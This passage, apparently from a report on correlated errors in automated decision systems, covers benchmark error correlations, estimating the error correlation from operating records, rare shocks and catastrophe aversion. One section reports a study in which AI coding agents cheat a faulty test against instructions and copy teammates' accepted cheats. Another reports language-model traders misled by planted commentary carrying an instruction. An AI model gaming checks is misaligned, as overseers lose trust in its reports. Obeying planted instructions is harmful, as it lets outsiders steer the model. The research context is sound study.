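Other researchers have calculated correlations between errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates by 15 models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judge which of two answers is better. The paper compares "frontier" models, the most capable, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) had one AI agent hand its work to another on 18,000 missions, and a program scored the missions by fixed rules.

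| Whose errors | Kind of error | Correlation | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | Mission failed or not | 0.92 | Bhardwaj and colleagues |
| One model answering twice | Size and direction of the error in an estimate | 0.91 | *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* |
| Two different models | Size and direction of the error in an estimate | 0.59 | *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* |
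| Two frontier models from different companies | Wrong judgement or not | 0.42 | *Agreement Overstates Evidence* |
| A frontier model and an open-weight model | Wrong judgement or not | 0.07 | *Agreement Overstates Evidence* |

Every row concerns errors on the same case, so none of these figures is ρ.

At a correlation of 0.59, asking more models soon stops helping. Thirty estimates from different models are equivalent to only 30/(1 + 29 × 0.59), or about 1.7, independent estimates. One model's repeated answers are even more alike because it misses the same questions in the same direction each time. Repeated answers from the same run varied almost independently around the model's average answer to a question. But some models' runs used different versions of the prompt, which made answers from the same run shift together. For six models, these shared shifts accounted for up to 11% of the variance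 of the errors.

In the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the two copies of one model failed together on 90% of the missions on which at least one failed. Replacing the second copy with a different model made the failures less correlated, but choosing that model from a different vendor did not reduce the correlation significantly further.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports that three AI models made highly correlated forecasting errors. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), and the correlations between the errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74 for the three pairs of models. The events had already happened, so the models may have seen some answers in their training data. But excluding the 27% of questions with the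 clearest signs of this only changed the average correlation from 0.77 to 0.78.

A more serious problem is that both errors contain the same outcome, so they are correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose half of the questions turn out as yes and two programs choose their forecasts at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each forecast has a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between the errors is:

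(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

Two random number generators would therefore look about as correlated as GPT-4o and Gemini. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research. People's errors would probably exceed that range too if someone calculated them this way. Better evidence of a shared weakness is that all three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. (A constant bias like this has no effect on the correlation.)

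### Shared data, base models and news

Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, studied how models come to share errors. Two of them work for Munich Re, which insures other insurers. They first trained several kinds of prediction program on the same California house-price data. The programs' errors were all positively correlated, and three of the programs had correlations above 0.7 with each other. They then trained eight versions of one program, leaving a different piece of information out of each. The errors were again correlated, most strongly among versions that lacked only unimportant information. Both experiments measure between-system correlation.

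In their third experiment, Li, Sarna and Lin adapted a range of foundation models, which are general models that developers adjust for particular uses, to several tasks and measured how the tasks' average error rates were correlated. On all four image tasks, programs built on VGG16 and VGG19 made fewer errors than programs built on ResNet50 or ResNet101. An operator who builds several programs on one foundation model should therefore expect their error rates to be high or low together. This resembles a common shock, but the experiment compared different foundation models, not successive versions of one. The researchers also used small samples and didn't try to make the programs accurate, so commercial systems could have quite different correlations.

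*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models as traders in 64 market scenarios. The researchers removed the part of each model's trading explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then measured how strongly the remainders were correlated between pairs of models. The correlation was stronger in pairs of more capable models, but having the same developer made no significant difference. Averaging over more and more models could reduce the variance of the remainder only from 0.021 to 0.010, implying an average correlation of about 0.48.

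Some of these remainders may be sensible reactions to other information rather than errors. The 21 pairs also come from only seven models, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent observations would be.

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market. Traders based on language models brought the price closer to the true value when they had accurate information, and adding more of them brought it closer still. But when all the traders read the same false commentary that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high, the average gap between price and value grew to five to seven times the gap with random traders alone. The commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower value, so the models were partly following instructions. It misled all three of the models tested, so mixing them would have given little protection. A shared false input can therefore cause correlated errors even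 in systems that have no flaw in common.

### What would independent models look like?

To call models too similar, researchers need to know how often independent models would agree. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show that the answer can make most of the measured similarity disappear. (Garg is also one of the authors of *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*.)

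Their main example is question difficulty. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy, with an error rate of 5%, and half are hard, with an error rate of 45%. Two models answer each question independently at these rates, so each is wrong 25% of the time. A baseline that uses only accuracy predicts that both will be wrong on 6.25% of the questions, but both are wrong on 10.25% because their errors are concentrated in the hard half. The correlation between their errors is 0.21, although neither model's error on a given question affects the other's.

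Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two leaderboards with a method from educational testing called item response theory. It predicts the chance of a correct response from a model's ability θ and two properties of the item, a and d:

P[correct] = Φ(a × θ + d)

A higher d means an easier item, and the parameter a measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Each answer option counts as an item, so a tempting wrong option is a difficult item. The researchers subtracted the predicted chance from the actual response and correlated the remainders between models. When the formula left out difficulty, most pairs of models looked strongly correlated, as in earlier studies. Including difficulty almost eliminated the correlation on HELM, where it became slightly negative for some pairs, but only reduced it on Hugging Face.

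The HELM models may fail together only because some questions are hard for everyone, or they may share blind spots. The data are consistent with both explanations, because the researchers estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so questions in a blind spot shared by all the models would look hard. A second experiment shows how this can happen. Jo and colleagues trained 40 random forests, which are all the same type of program, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. When compared only with each other, the forests appeared almost uncorrelated. When the researchers added other types of program, the forests began to look similar, because it was now clear that some of the "hard" cases were hard only for them.

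A flexible enough baseline can explain away any correlation. For example, it could have a separate type of question for every possible pattern of right and wrong answers across the models. A question's type would then determine which models get it wrong, leaving no correlation to explain. Jo and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers justify what their baseline may explain, try several reasonable baselines and investigate any differences.

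Despite this objection, the counts of joint failures are still valid for an operator deciding whether to add a second system. If a claim is hard for every system, two systems will both get it wrong, whatever the reason. But the objection makes it doubtful that the overlap comes from shared training or design, and that more varied models would therefore remove it. People, who share no software, can also fail on the same cases. Toups and colleagues compared two programs and two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions. Both pairs were right together or wrong together more often than independent errors would predict, and the pattern was even stronger for the dermatologists than for the programs.

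Some evidence of shared flaws also survives. On Hugging Face, the remaining correlation matched the models' developers and families, not the subjects of the questions, and Jo and colleagues conclude that some real similarity exists. The experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues is stronger evidence because they deliberately changed the model. General difficulty cannot easily explain why two copies of one model failed together more than two different models did on the same kind of mission. (The handoff itself may explain part of the link, since the second agent depends on the first one's work, but this was true in every version of the experiment.)

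The correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges also hardly changed when *Agreement Overstates Evidence* adjusted for question difficulty, which it measured with the open-weight models. This method avoids estimating difficulty only from the models whose errors are being compared. However, the adjustment would miss questions that are hard only for frontier models, and it might not remove the effect of mistakes in the answer key.

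Mistakes in the answer key could make better models look more correlated. Suppose the key is wrong on 2% of questions with two options, and two models otherwise err independently. If each model has a true error rate of 20%, their measured errors have a correlation of about 0.04. If the true error rate is 3%, the correlation rises to about 0.37, because many of the measured errors are on questions that both models answered correctly but the key marks wrong. The effect may be small in some tests. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, a check of the answer key flagged 5.5% of the questions, and removing them changed the models' shared errors by only about 5%.

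It is less certain that similarity rises with capability than that models fail together. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty does not explain the trend. The reanalysis by Jo and colleagues mainly concerns the level of similarity, not the trend. The trading result has a similar weakness because Ross and colleagues removed only the reaction to the price gap, so capable models that respond sensibly to other market information would still look correlated. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a baseline that could help. It estimates how often two wrong answers coincide on each question from all the other models, which accounts for tempting wrong options.

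### Cheating that spreads between agents

Errors can also become correlated when one agent copies another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests that checked its code was faulty, so every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to pass this test. An honest agent could either submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test.

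Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" or "rejected". When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated.

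Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheating agent in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Not all of this cheating was copying, because in another experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing only honest teammates fail. The experiments that changed only the record are better evidence that one agent's cheating causes another's.

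The two rates of 94% and 4% fit the mixture model. Suppose that one team in ten starts with an accepted cheat in its record, and that everyone in the team sees it. The average rate of cheating is then 13%, and the correlation between two agents in the same team is:

ρ = (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.90²) / (0.13 × 0.87) = 0.64

This correlation is between different pieces of work in the same period, so it is a ρ in the sense used for the yearly total. It falls to 0.17 if only one team in 100 starts with a cheat. The experiments cannot show which figure is more realistic, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Cheating sometimes began without a planted cheat, as in the first round of one experiment, when the record was empty and 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced most of this to a statement to agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

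Nagaraj and Lee's model of a fault that passes from agent to agent describes this kind of spread. No agent has to receive a faulty update, although the agents share a willingness to copy. That willingness varies between models. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. Every OpenAI model tested copied cheats that had been accepted, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw one. None of the agents in the networks cheated, however, when they moved on to a second problem. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so it is unclear how readily other errors, such as a misread rule on a benefit claim, would spread.

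### Why benchmark correlations are not ρ

Putting a correlation from a benchmark, or standard test, into the variance formula can give a wildly wrong answer.

The earlier caseload had 100,000 hard claims with an error rate of 0.91% and 900,000 easy claims with an error rate of 0.01%. If two programs each decide all of these claims and err independently on every one, their errors still have a between-system correlation of about 0.007, because both programs do worse on the hard claims. Each program's ρ is zero, so its yearly total of errors has a standard deviation of about 32. Using 0.007 as ρ would give a standard deviation of about 2,700. Using the 0.42 found for frontier judges would give about 20,500, twenty times the average number of errors.

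The mistake can also go the other way. A benchmark usually tests one version of a model at one time. If that version has a fault that raises its error rate on every kind of case, the benchmark shows lower accuracy but not whether the next version will be better or worse. In the mixture model, the benchmark provides a single draw of the error rate Q, while ρ depends on how much Q varies between draws.

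There is some evidence that deployed models change often. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that undisclosed changes were common among 189 services that let customers' software use a language model. Each service was checked hourly for more than four months for changes in the probabilities that its model gave to possible next words. For one provider, Fireworks, the checks detected 2.2 changes per service per year. But such a change can make answers better, worse or no different.

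*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) compares the scores chatbots gave on different days. Scores from consecutive days differed more than scores from two runs on the same day, but the order of the items also changed from day to day, which may explain some of the difference. Such judgements also have no agreed right answer, so an error rate can't be calculated.

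*GardenBench* (2026) comes closer because it tests deployed models every day on questions it can score. Performance varied from day to day, more for some models than for others. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse on 27 July 2026 than on the day before, and two days later OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. But the benchmark is small, so chance alone would make its daily scores vary.

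None of these three studies measures how much a deployed system's true error rate varies from one period to the next, so an operator would have to estimate that from its own records. Short daily tests are especially unsuitable for very accurate systems. At an error rate of 0.1%, a test of 1,000 cases produces one error on average, and even if the error rate doubles, there is a 14% chance that it produces none.

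## Can an operator measure the correlation before a bad year?

An operator that records its errors can estimate ρ from how much the totals vary between periods. The estimate reflects causes that change the error rate often, such as monthly releases, but gives almost no information about a fault that occurs once in several decades.

### Estimating ρ from monthly totals

Let n be the number of decisions in each period and s² the observed variance of the period totals. Solving the variance formula for ρ gives what statisticians call a moment estimator:

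ρ ≈ (s² − n p(1 − p)) / (n(n − 1) p(1 − p))

The numerator is the variance left after subtracting the binomial variance. The denominator is what the correlation term would add to the variance if ρ were 1.

A million decisions a year is about 83,333 a month, with an average of 83 errors and a binomial standard deviation of about 9. Suppose that an operator's twelve monthly totals have a standard deviation of 30. Then:

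ρ ≈ (900 − 83) / (83,333 × 83,332 × 0.000999) ≈ 0.00012

Shared causes account for about nine tenths of the variance here, although ρ is only about one in 10,000.

Twelve months is a small sample. If the monthly totals are roughly normal, the 95% confidence interval for their true standard deviation runs from 21 to 51, so ρ could be anywhere from 0.00005 to 0.00036. The uncertainty is greater if a few bad months produce most of the errors. The standard error of the estimated variance is 43% of the variance for normal totals, but 83% if the monthly rates follow an exponential distribution. When errors are independent, the estimate of ρ is negative more than half the time.

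How long each rate lasts affects the yearly total even more. If the rate changes every month, the interval for ρ gives a 1-in-100-year total between 1,180 and 1,460, with a central estimate of 1,260. If a rate with the same ρ lasts all year, the central estimate is 1,970. Monthly totals from a single year can't reveal a year-long rate, because it raises or lowers all twelve together without adding to the differences between them.

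Corporate defaults show this persistence. *Temporal Coarse-Graining of Latent Default-Probability Paths Generates Effective Default Correlation* (Mori, 2026) analysed monthly defaults from 1981 to 2021 among companies rated by Standard & Poor's. If the monthly default probabilities had been unrelated, averaging over twelve months would have cut the variance of the default rate to about a twelfth, but it fell much less. A model in which one shared default probability drifts from month to month reproduced the pattern without any further link between the companies. An operator with several years of data can run a similar check by comparing quarterly and monthly totals. The quarterly variance is about three times the monthly variance if the months are unrelated, and up to nine times if one rate lasts the whole quarter.

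Persistence also makes the estimate of ρ too low. In *Moment Estimators for Autocorrelated Time Series and their Application to Default Correlations*, Frei and Wunsch (2018) trace the problem to short records in which neighbouring periods resemble each other. The observed variance is calculated around the average of the same few months, so it is small if those months all belong to one good spell. If each month's error rate has a correlation of 0.9 with the previous month's, the variance observed over twelve months is, on average, only about a third of the true variance. Frei and Wunsch offer a correction based on the resemblance between periods in the record, but that resemblance is also hard to estimate from a short record.

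Having more cases per month does little to improve an estimate of the correlation, ρ. According to *Asset correlation estimation for inhomogeneous exposure pools* (2017), the bias of many estimators depends more on the number of periods than on the number of borrowers. In *Small-Sample Estimation of Models of Portfolio Credit Risk* (2010), Gordy and Heitfield found large biases at realistic sample sizes, and large improvements from assuming that groups of borrowers share some parameters. An operator could similarly assume one ρ for several types of claim, but this is risky because ρ varied widely between variables in the fertility surveys.

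A confidence interval may not reveal the bias. In *Estimating Default Probability and Correlation using Stan*, Pinera-Esquivel (2024) simulated four records of 20 periods each, with known correlations between the borrowers' hidden scores. For the two records with the lower correlation, the 95% intervals from two standard methods missed the true value. Intervals from a Bayesian method, which combines the data with a prior belief about the correlation, contained the true value for all four records. Four records are too few to establish how often any of these methods fails.

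### Changes that look like correlation

Monthly totals can vary for reasons that have nothing to do with shared faults. If half the months bring 60,000 claims and the other half about 107,000, a program with independent errors and a constant error rate will average 60 errors in the quiet months and 107 in the busy ones. The formula above would then give a ρ of about 0.00008. To avoid this, the operator can compare each month's total, Sₜ, with the number expected from that month's volume, nₜ:

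ρ ≈ Σ[(Sₜ − nₜp)² − nₜp(1 − p)] / Σ[nₜ(nₜ − 1)p(1 − p)]

Audit effort is harder to correct for, because an operator counts only the errors that somebody finds. Suppose a program's errors are independent, and auditors find all of them in six months of the year but only half in the other six. The recorded monthly totals then average 83 and 42, which again gives a ρ of about 0.00008. An operator can prevent this by reviewing the same share of decisions every month, chosen at random and checked by the same method. Some errors also surface only on appeal, perhaps a year later, so the latest months look better than they were. Insurers make an allowance for claims "incurred but not reported", and *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) suggests that software companies do the same for usage that reaches their billing systems late.

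An unexpected run of hard claims widens the spread of the yearly total, so ρ should include it, but not predictable changes in the caseload. If students with complicated incomes apply every September, the operator should compare September with earlier Septembers, or the seasonal pattern will look like correlation.

The long-run rate can also shift for decades. *Identifiability of Contagion Components amid Environmental Fluctuations in Aggregated Default Counts* (Mori, 2026) analyses Moody's records of corporate defaults, in which the average yearly default rate was 0.26% from 1950 to 1979 and 1.57% from 1980 to 2023. An analyst who relied on the first thirty years would have expected about a sixth of the defaults that followed. The share of companies with riskier ratings rose from 28% to 39%, but that change alone would have raised the rate only to about 0.4%.

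Even the full 104-year record leaves the correlation uncertain. For the companies with the safest ratings, the estimated default correlation is about 0.002 when calculated directly from the yearly counts, but 0.008 when Mori fits a probit-normal model to the same counts.

### What a million test cases measure

Testing offers far more cases than a monthly audit, but cases tested together share their conditions. The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would carry as much information about the long-run error rate:

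Effective sample size = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.001, a million cases tested under one set of conditions are worth about 1,000 independent ones. The first 10,000 are worth 909, so the other 990,000 add only about 90. No test under a single set of conditions can be worth more than 1/ρ independent cases.

The large test still measures the version under test precisely. At an error rate of 0.1%, a million cases give that version's rate with a standard error of 0.003 percentage points. But with a ρ of 0.001, the rate varies between versions with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, about thirty times as much, so the test predicts the next version's rate poorly.

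A fixed number of test cases gives more information when spread over more versions. Testing twelve versions with unrelated error rates on 10,000 cases each gives as much information as about 10,900 independent cases, while testing a single version on all 120,000 gives as much as 992.

A change in procedure has the same effect as a new version. The Child Benefit pilot, for example, did not test the order of checks that the rollout used. Bhardwaj and colleagues build this limit into their reliability certificates for groups of AI agents. A certificate covers only the tested model versions, mix of tasks and arrangement of agents, and lapses when any of them changes.

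### Why rare shocks escape the record

If a common shock has a yearly probability of 1 in 100, the chance of ten years without one is about 90%. To be 95% confident that the yearly probability is below 1%, an operator needs 299 years without a shock, the shortest run that would have at most a 5% chance of occurring if the probability were 1%.

| Yearly probability of a shock | Chance of ten clean years | Clean years needed for 95% confidence that the probability is lower |
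|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 35% | 29 |
| 1 in 50 | 82% | 149 |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 2,995 |

Ten clean years rule out, with 95% confidence, only shocks with a yearly probability above 26%. High correlation also tends to make typical years quiet, so a good record is weak evidence of a low ρ.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the failure rate, the probability that a system with a clean record of length t₀ will run for a further time t without failure is:

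t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After ten clean years, the chance of ten more is therefore 50%, and the chance of a failure in the next year is 1 in 11. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly had no more than three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. They also cite data from several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running time.

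An automated decision system seldom stays the same for ten years, let alone 300. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only a long period of operation afterwards can give confidence that it has not. Every update therefore makes the earlier record less relevant. If an operator instead treats releases as repeated trials and starts with no knowledge of their success rate, the probability that the next release will be faultless after n faultless ones is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten faultless releases, the chance that the next is faulty is still 1 in 12.

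Thirty operators could in principle collect 300 years of experience in a decade, provided their systems are similar enough to have the same yearly probability of a shock but separate enough for their shocks to be independent. If all thirty use the same AI model, a faulty release can affect them all at once, and their combined experience may provide little more evidence than one operator's ten years.

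A clean record can even reduce confidence. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain that software failures cluster when difficult inputs arrive one after another, or when a first failure corrupts the program's internal state. They calculate the lowest confidence consistent with an assessor's initial beliefs and the test results. If the assessor starts with too little confidence, a long run of successes eventually lowers it. One explanation is that a system with rare, independent failures should fail sooner or later, so a very long clean run begins to suggest that failures come in long spells and the test fell between them. In some cases a few failures would leave the assessor more confident than none, because isolated failures are evidence against long spells of failure.

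Fitting a model to ordinary years does not make up for the lack of data on bad ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove, for groups of AI agents, that if a model overstates reliability because it misrepresents how failures are linked, its confidence bound eventually becomes almost certain to be wrong as data accumulate. The additional data narrow the estimate around the wrong value. An operator who fits a beta-binomial model to hundreds of months without a shock faces the same problem.

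### Substitutes for a long record

Since no operator can wait 300 years, other evidence has to supply the frequency and size of rare shocks.

Stress tests are best at measuring how many errors a fault causes. An operator can remove a data feed, supply last year's benefit rates or change the layout of a form, then count the wrong decisions. This gives an estimate of p₁, the error rate during a shock, for each fault tested, but no information about q, the yearly probability of the fault. The results also extend poorly to untested faults. Engineers can load a beam beyond its normal use and infer that it will be safe under smaller loads, but Littlewood and Strigini note that software usually lacks this continuity, because its failures depend on particular combinations of events. They regard stress testing of software mainly as a way to find bugs.

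Tests across versions come closest to measuring ρ directly. The operator can run past and present versions on large samples of the same kinds of cases, then apply the moment estimator with versions in place of months. The estimate can show how much updates alone change the error rate, including updates the operator tested but never released. It doesn't capture faults in incoming data or changes in the caseload. An estimate from ten versions is also about as uncertain as one from ten months, and the ten versions probably won't include a rare bad release.

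Near misses, such as faulty updates that reviewers catch before release, are more common than shocks, but counting them alone does little to make up for the short record. Suppose reviewers catch two faulty updates a year for ten years and miss none. At 95% confidence, the share they miss could still be as high as 14%, or about 0.28 missed faults a year, which is hardly a tighter limit than ten clean years give on their own. The count becomes much more useful if the operator also measures the share missed, for example by planting 300 artificial faults in a test copy of the system. If the checks catch all 300, the share missed is probably below 1%, which implies fewer than one missed fault in 50 years. This works only if the planted faults are as hard to catch as real ones, and it is least reliable for kinds of fault that the checks cannot detect at all.

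Experts can identify shared components and describe faults that have not happened yet. Their estimates of frequency are harder to trust because there is so little evidence to correct them. Suppose an expert considers yearly probabilities of 1 in 20 and 1 in 500 equally likely. After ten clean years, the 1 in 20 figure still has a 38% chance of being the right one, and the average estimate falls only from 2.6% to 2.0% a year. Littlewood and Strigini accept strong prior beliefs only if those beliefs have a scientific basis, and they think claims for software development methods usually lack one. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, use judgement more cautiously. They calculate the worst-case probability of future failure-free operation across a whole collection of starting assumptions, so an expert does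 not have to defend a single one.

The remaining substitute is experience with other systems. Gomes writes that historical loss data on AI catastrophes do not exist at the frequency needed to estimate how strongly extreme losses occur together, and therefore calls calibration from cloud outages, attacks or faults in the software supply chain, and faulty model releases "the only path". A provider's complete incident log is especially valuable because, unlike a collection of published failures, it includes the quiet months. An operator could use it to estimate how often the provider's changes go wrong and how many customers they reach.

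However, outages are a poor guide to how long a decision fault will last, because customers notice at once when a service stops, but a wrong decision can look exactly like a right one. An operator who based exposure windows on cloud outages would probably make them far too short for a fault like the one in Michigan, which lasted nearly two years.

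## Is one year of many failures worse than the same failures spread out?

An operator who can't measure the chance of a rare shock can still pay to reduce it, for instance by testing each update more thoroughly. The operator could instead spend the same money on lowering the error rate in ordinary years. The better choice depends on whether 10,000 failures in one year are worse than 1,000 failures in each of ten years.

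### If every failure does the same harm

Suppose that each failure does h units of harm, however many others occur in the same year. The expected harm is then:

E[h × S] = h × E[S] = h × N × p

The error correlation ρ does not appear in this formula. If h is 1, the caseworker office and the program office both cause an average of 1,000 units of harm a year, and so does a program that gets every decision wrong in one year out of 1,000. An operator who wants only to minimize expected harm should spend the money wherever it prevents the most failures, regardless of how those failures cluster.

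An objection to correlated errors therefore needs a further premise. One is that the operator is averse to risk and would accept a slightly higher average number of failures to make the yearly total more predictable. Another is that harm grows faster than the number of failures, so that the 5,000th failure in a year does more damage than the 50th. Mathematically, both replace the yearly total with a function of it that curves upwards, whose average rises when the totals spread out. If harm is proportional to the square of the total, for example, a year with no failures and a year with 2,000 together do twice as much harm as two years with 1,000 each. Aversion to risk is a preference on which reasonable people can differ, but evidence can settle whether harm grows faster than the number of failures.

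### An office that can repair 2,000 failures a year

Harm can grow faster than the count simply because staff can correct only so many errors at once. Suppose that each failure costs 1 unit, that an office can repair 2,000 failures a year, and that each failure it doesn't repair costs a further 10 units, perhaps because a family falls behind on its rent. The cost of a year with S failures is:

Cost = S + 10 × max(S − 2,000, 0)

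A year with 1,000 failures costs 1,000 units, and a year with 5,000 costs 35,000.

If errors are independent, the total practically never reaches 2,000, so the average cost is 1,000 units a year. With a ρ of one in 1,000, the total nearly follows an exponential distribution and exceeds 2,000 with a probability of e⁻², or 13.5%. When an exponential quantity exceeds some level, the average excess equals the quantity's overall average, which is 1,000 here. The office therefore leaves an average of 0.135 × 1,000 = 135 failures a year unrepaired, and its average cost is:

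1,000 + 10 × 135 = 2,350

The table gives the beta-binomial results for other correlations.

| Error correlation ρ | Average number of failures left unrepaired each year | Average yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1,010 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 135 | 2,350 |
| 1 in 100 | 613 | 7,130 |

At a ρ of one in 1,000, the operator reduces average harm more by removing the correlation than by cutting every year's failures by a tenth. The cut alone lowers average harm from 2,350 units to about 1,880, while removing the correlation lowers it to 1,000, even with the same average number of failures. If harm were proportional to the number of failures, the cut would be the better choice, at 900 units against 1,000. Independent errors would have to be about twice as common to do as much harm as the correlated ones.

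These figures depend heavily on the repair capacity. At the same correlation, the average cost would be only about 1,070 if the office could repair 5,000 failures a year, and about 4,680 if it could repair 1,000. The example also assumes the office never catches up on old cases in quieter years. If it does, and a delay costs less than 10 units, the correlation does less damage.

The repair cost doesn't always rise with the size of the worst year, either. The five common-shock systems compared earlier all have an error rate and a correlation of one in 1,000, but their shocks range from 2,000 failures every second year to 32,600 failures one year in 1,000. The average cost is about 1,090 units with the most frequent shock, 3,000 with a shock one year in ten, and 1,310 with the rarest. The largest shock adds fairly little to the average because it is rare and every unrepaired failure costs the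 same 10 units. If harm were proportional to the square of the total number of failures, all five systems would do equal harm on average, since the average square depends only on the mean and the variance. The rarest and largest shock is the worst of the five only if harm rises more steeply than the square.

Real offices run into limits of this kind. For example, eligible Child Benefit claimants were still waiting two months after HMRC had stopped opening enquiries. But a shared fault can be easier to notice than scattered errors, and one correction can repair many cases, as when HMRC automatically restored payments.

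### The dispute over catastrophe aversion

Safety analysts have argued since the 1970s about whether one accident that kills 100 people is worse than 100 accidents that kill one person each. In a common model, the social harm of an accident with N deaths is proportional to N^α, so an α above 1 gives extra weight to large accidents.

Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, argued that the evidence doesn't justify any formula based on the number of deaths alone, partly because people treat accidents as signals of future trouble. A small accident with a poorly understood technology can therefore affect society more than a large one with a familiar cause.

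This argument fits automated decisions well. Five wrong decisions that staff trace to yesterday's update may justify switching a program off, while 500 unrelated typing errors spread over a year may not. However, it is only an argument against judging accidents by size alone, so size may still matter. The extra cost in the repair example comes from the numbers of cases and staff, and would be the same if the public never heard about the failures.

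In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, the economists Rheinberger and Treich (2016) reviewed studies of what people prefer when put in the position of a planner whose choices affect other people's lives. They call one distribution of deaths more catastrophic than another if it is a "mean-preserving spread" of the other, which means that it has the same average but is at least as bad by every measure of harm that curves upwards. By this definition, a mixture model in which the error rate varies is always more catastrophic than the binomial model with the same average. Catastrophe aversion is a preference for the less spread-out distribution.

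In 13 of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich list, most people preferred the more catastrophic option. In three they preferred the less catastrophic one, and the other three were mixed. For example, Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people about deaths on the London Underground. 67% thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in a single accident, while 20% thought the single accident was worse. In a study of road accidents, Rheinberger estimated an α of 0.84. If that figure applied to yearly totals of wrong decisions, the nearly exponential case would do about 6% less harm than independent errors.

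There are good reasons not to rely on these preferences. All the choices about lives were hypothetical, and researchers typically told people to ignore wider costs, which excludes most of the ways harm could grow faster than the number of deaths. The answers also depend on wording. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people chose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. One programme had a certain result, while the other gambled on saving everyone or no one. When the outcomes were described as deaths, 78% chose the gamble, but when they were described as lives saved, 72% chose the certain result.

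People's aversion to catastrophe also depends on the kind of accident. It appeared in a study of nuclear accidents but not in Rheinberger's study of road accidents. Participants in the road study said the planner should be held accountable for many small accidents, but regarded rare large ones as random. They might have judged a large accident differently if someone had caused it with a faulty update.

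The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks that such preferences can be mistaken. He compares a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths with the certainty of 200 deaths. The expected number of deaths is the same, but Sunstein would give priority to the first risk, because losing most of a country's population would do far more than a million times the damage of losing 200 people. People may neglect such a risk because they find it hard to feel the difference between large numbers of deaths, a difficulty psychologists call "psychophysical numbing".

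The opposing view is that a planner should save as many people as possible, and that giving large accidents extra weight means accepting more deaths overall. This objection is strong if the extra weight reflects only a dislike of large numbers, but much weaker in Sunstein's example and the repair example, where the weight stands for additional harm that people would suffer. Rheinberger and Treich conclude that most participants don't want regulators to be catastrophe-averse about threats to life, though some official limits on accidents are stricter for large ones.

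Wrong decisions about benefits usually cost people money, and experiments can study monetary losses with real payments. Friedl and colleagues found that people would pay more to insure against a loss that struck them independently than against one that struck others at the same time. People seem to mind a loss less if they share it, which is evidence against correlation aversion among victims. But the finding concerns losses that are the same size either way, and a claimant in a bad year may also have to wait longer for the error to be corrected.

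### Sharing a risk equally

Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst, pointed out in 1980 that avoiding large accidents can conflict with sharing risk equally. Suppose two people face independent risks of death that add up to 20%. If each faces 10%, the chance that both die is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If one faces 5% and the other 15%, the chance that both die is 0.75%. The expected number of deaths is 0.2 either way, but the equal split makes two deaths more likely. It also slightly raises the chance that nobody dies.

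This effect also made the yearly total more predictable when claims differed in difficulty. In the extreme case, an operator who cared only about a predictable total would want the same 1,000 kinds of claim to fail every year and all others to succeed, though few people would call that an improvement.

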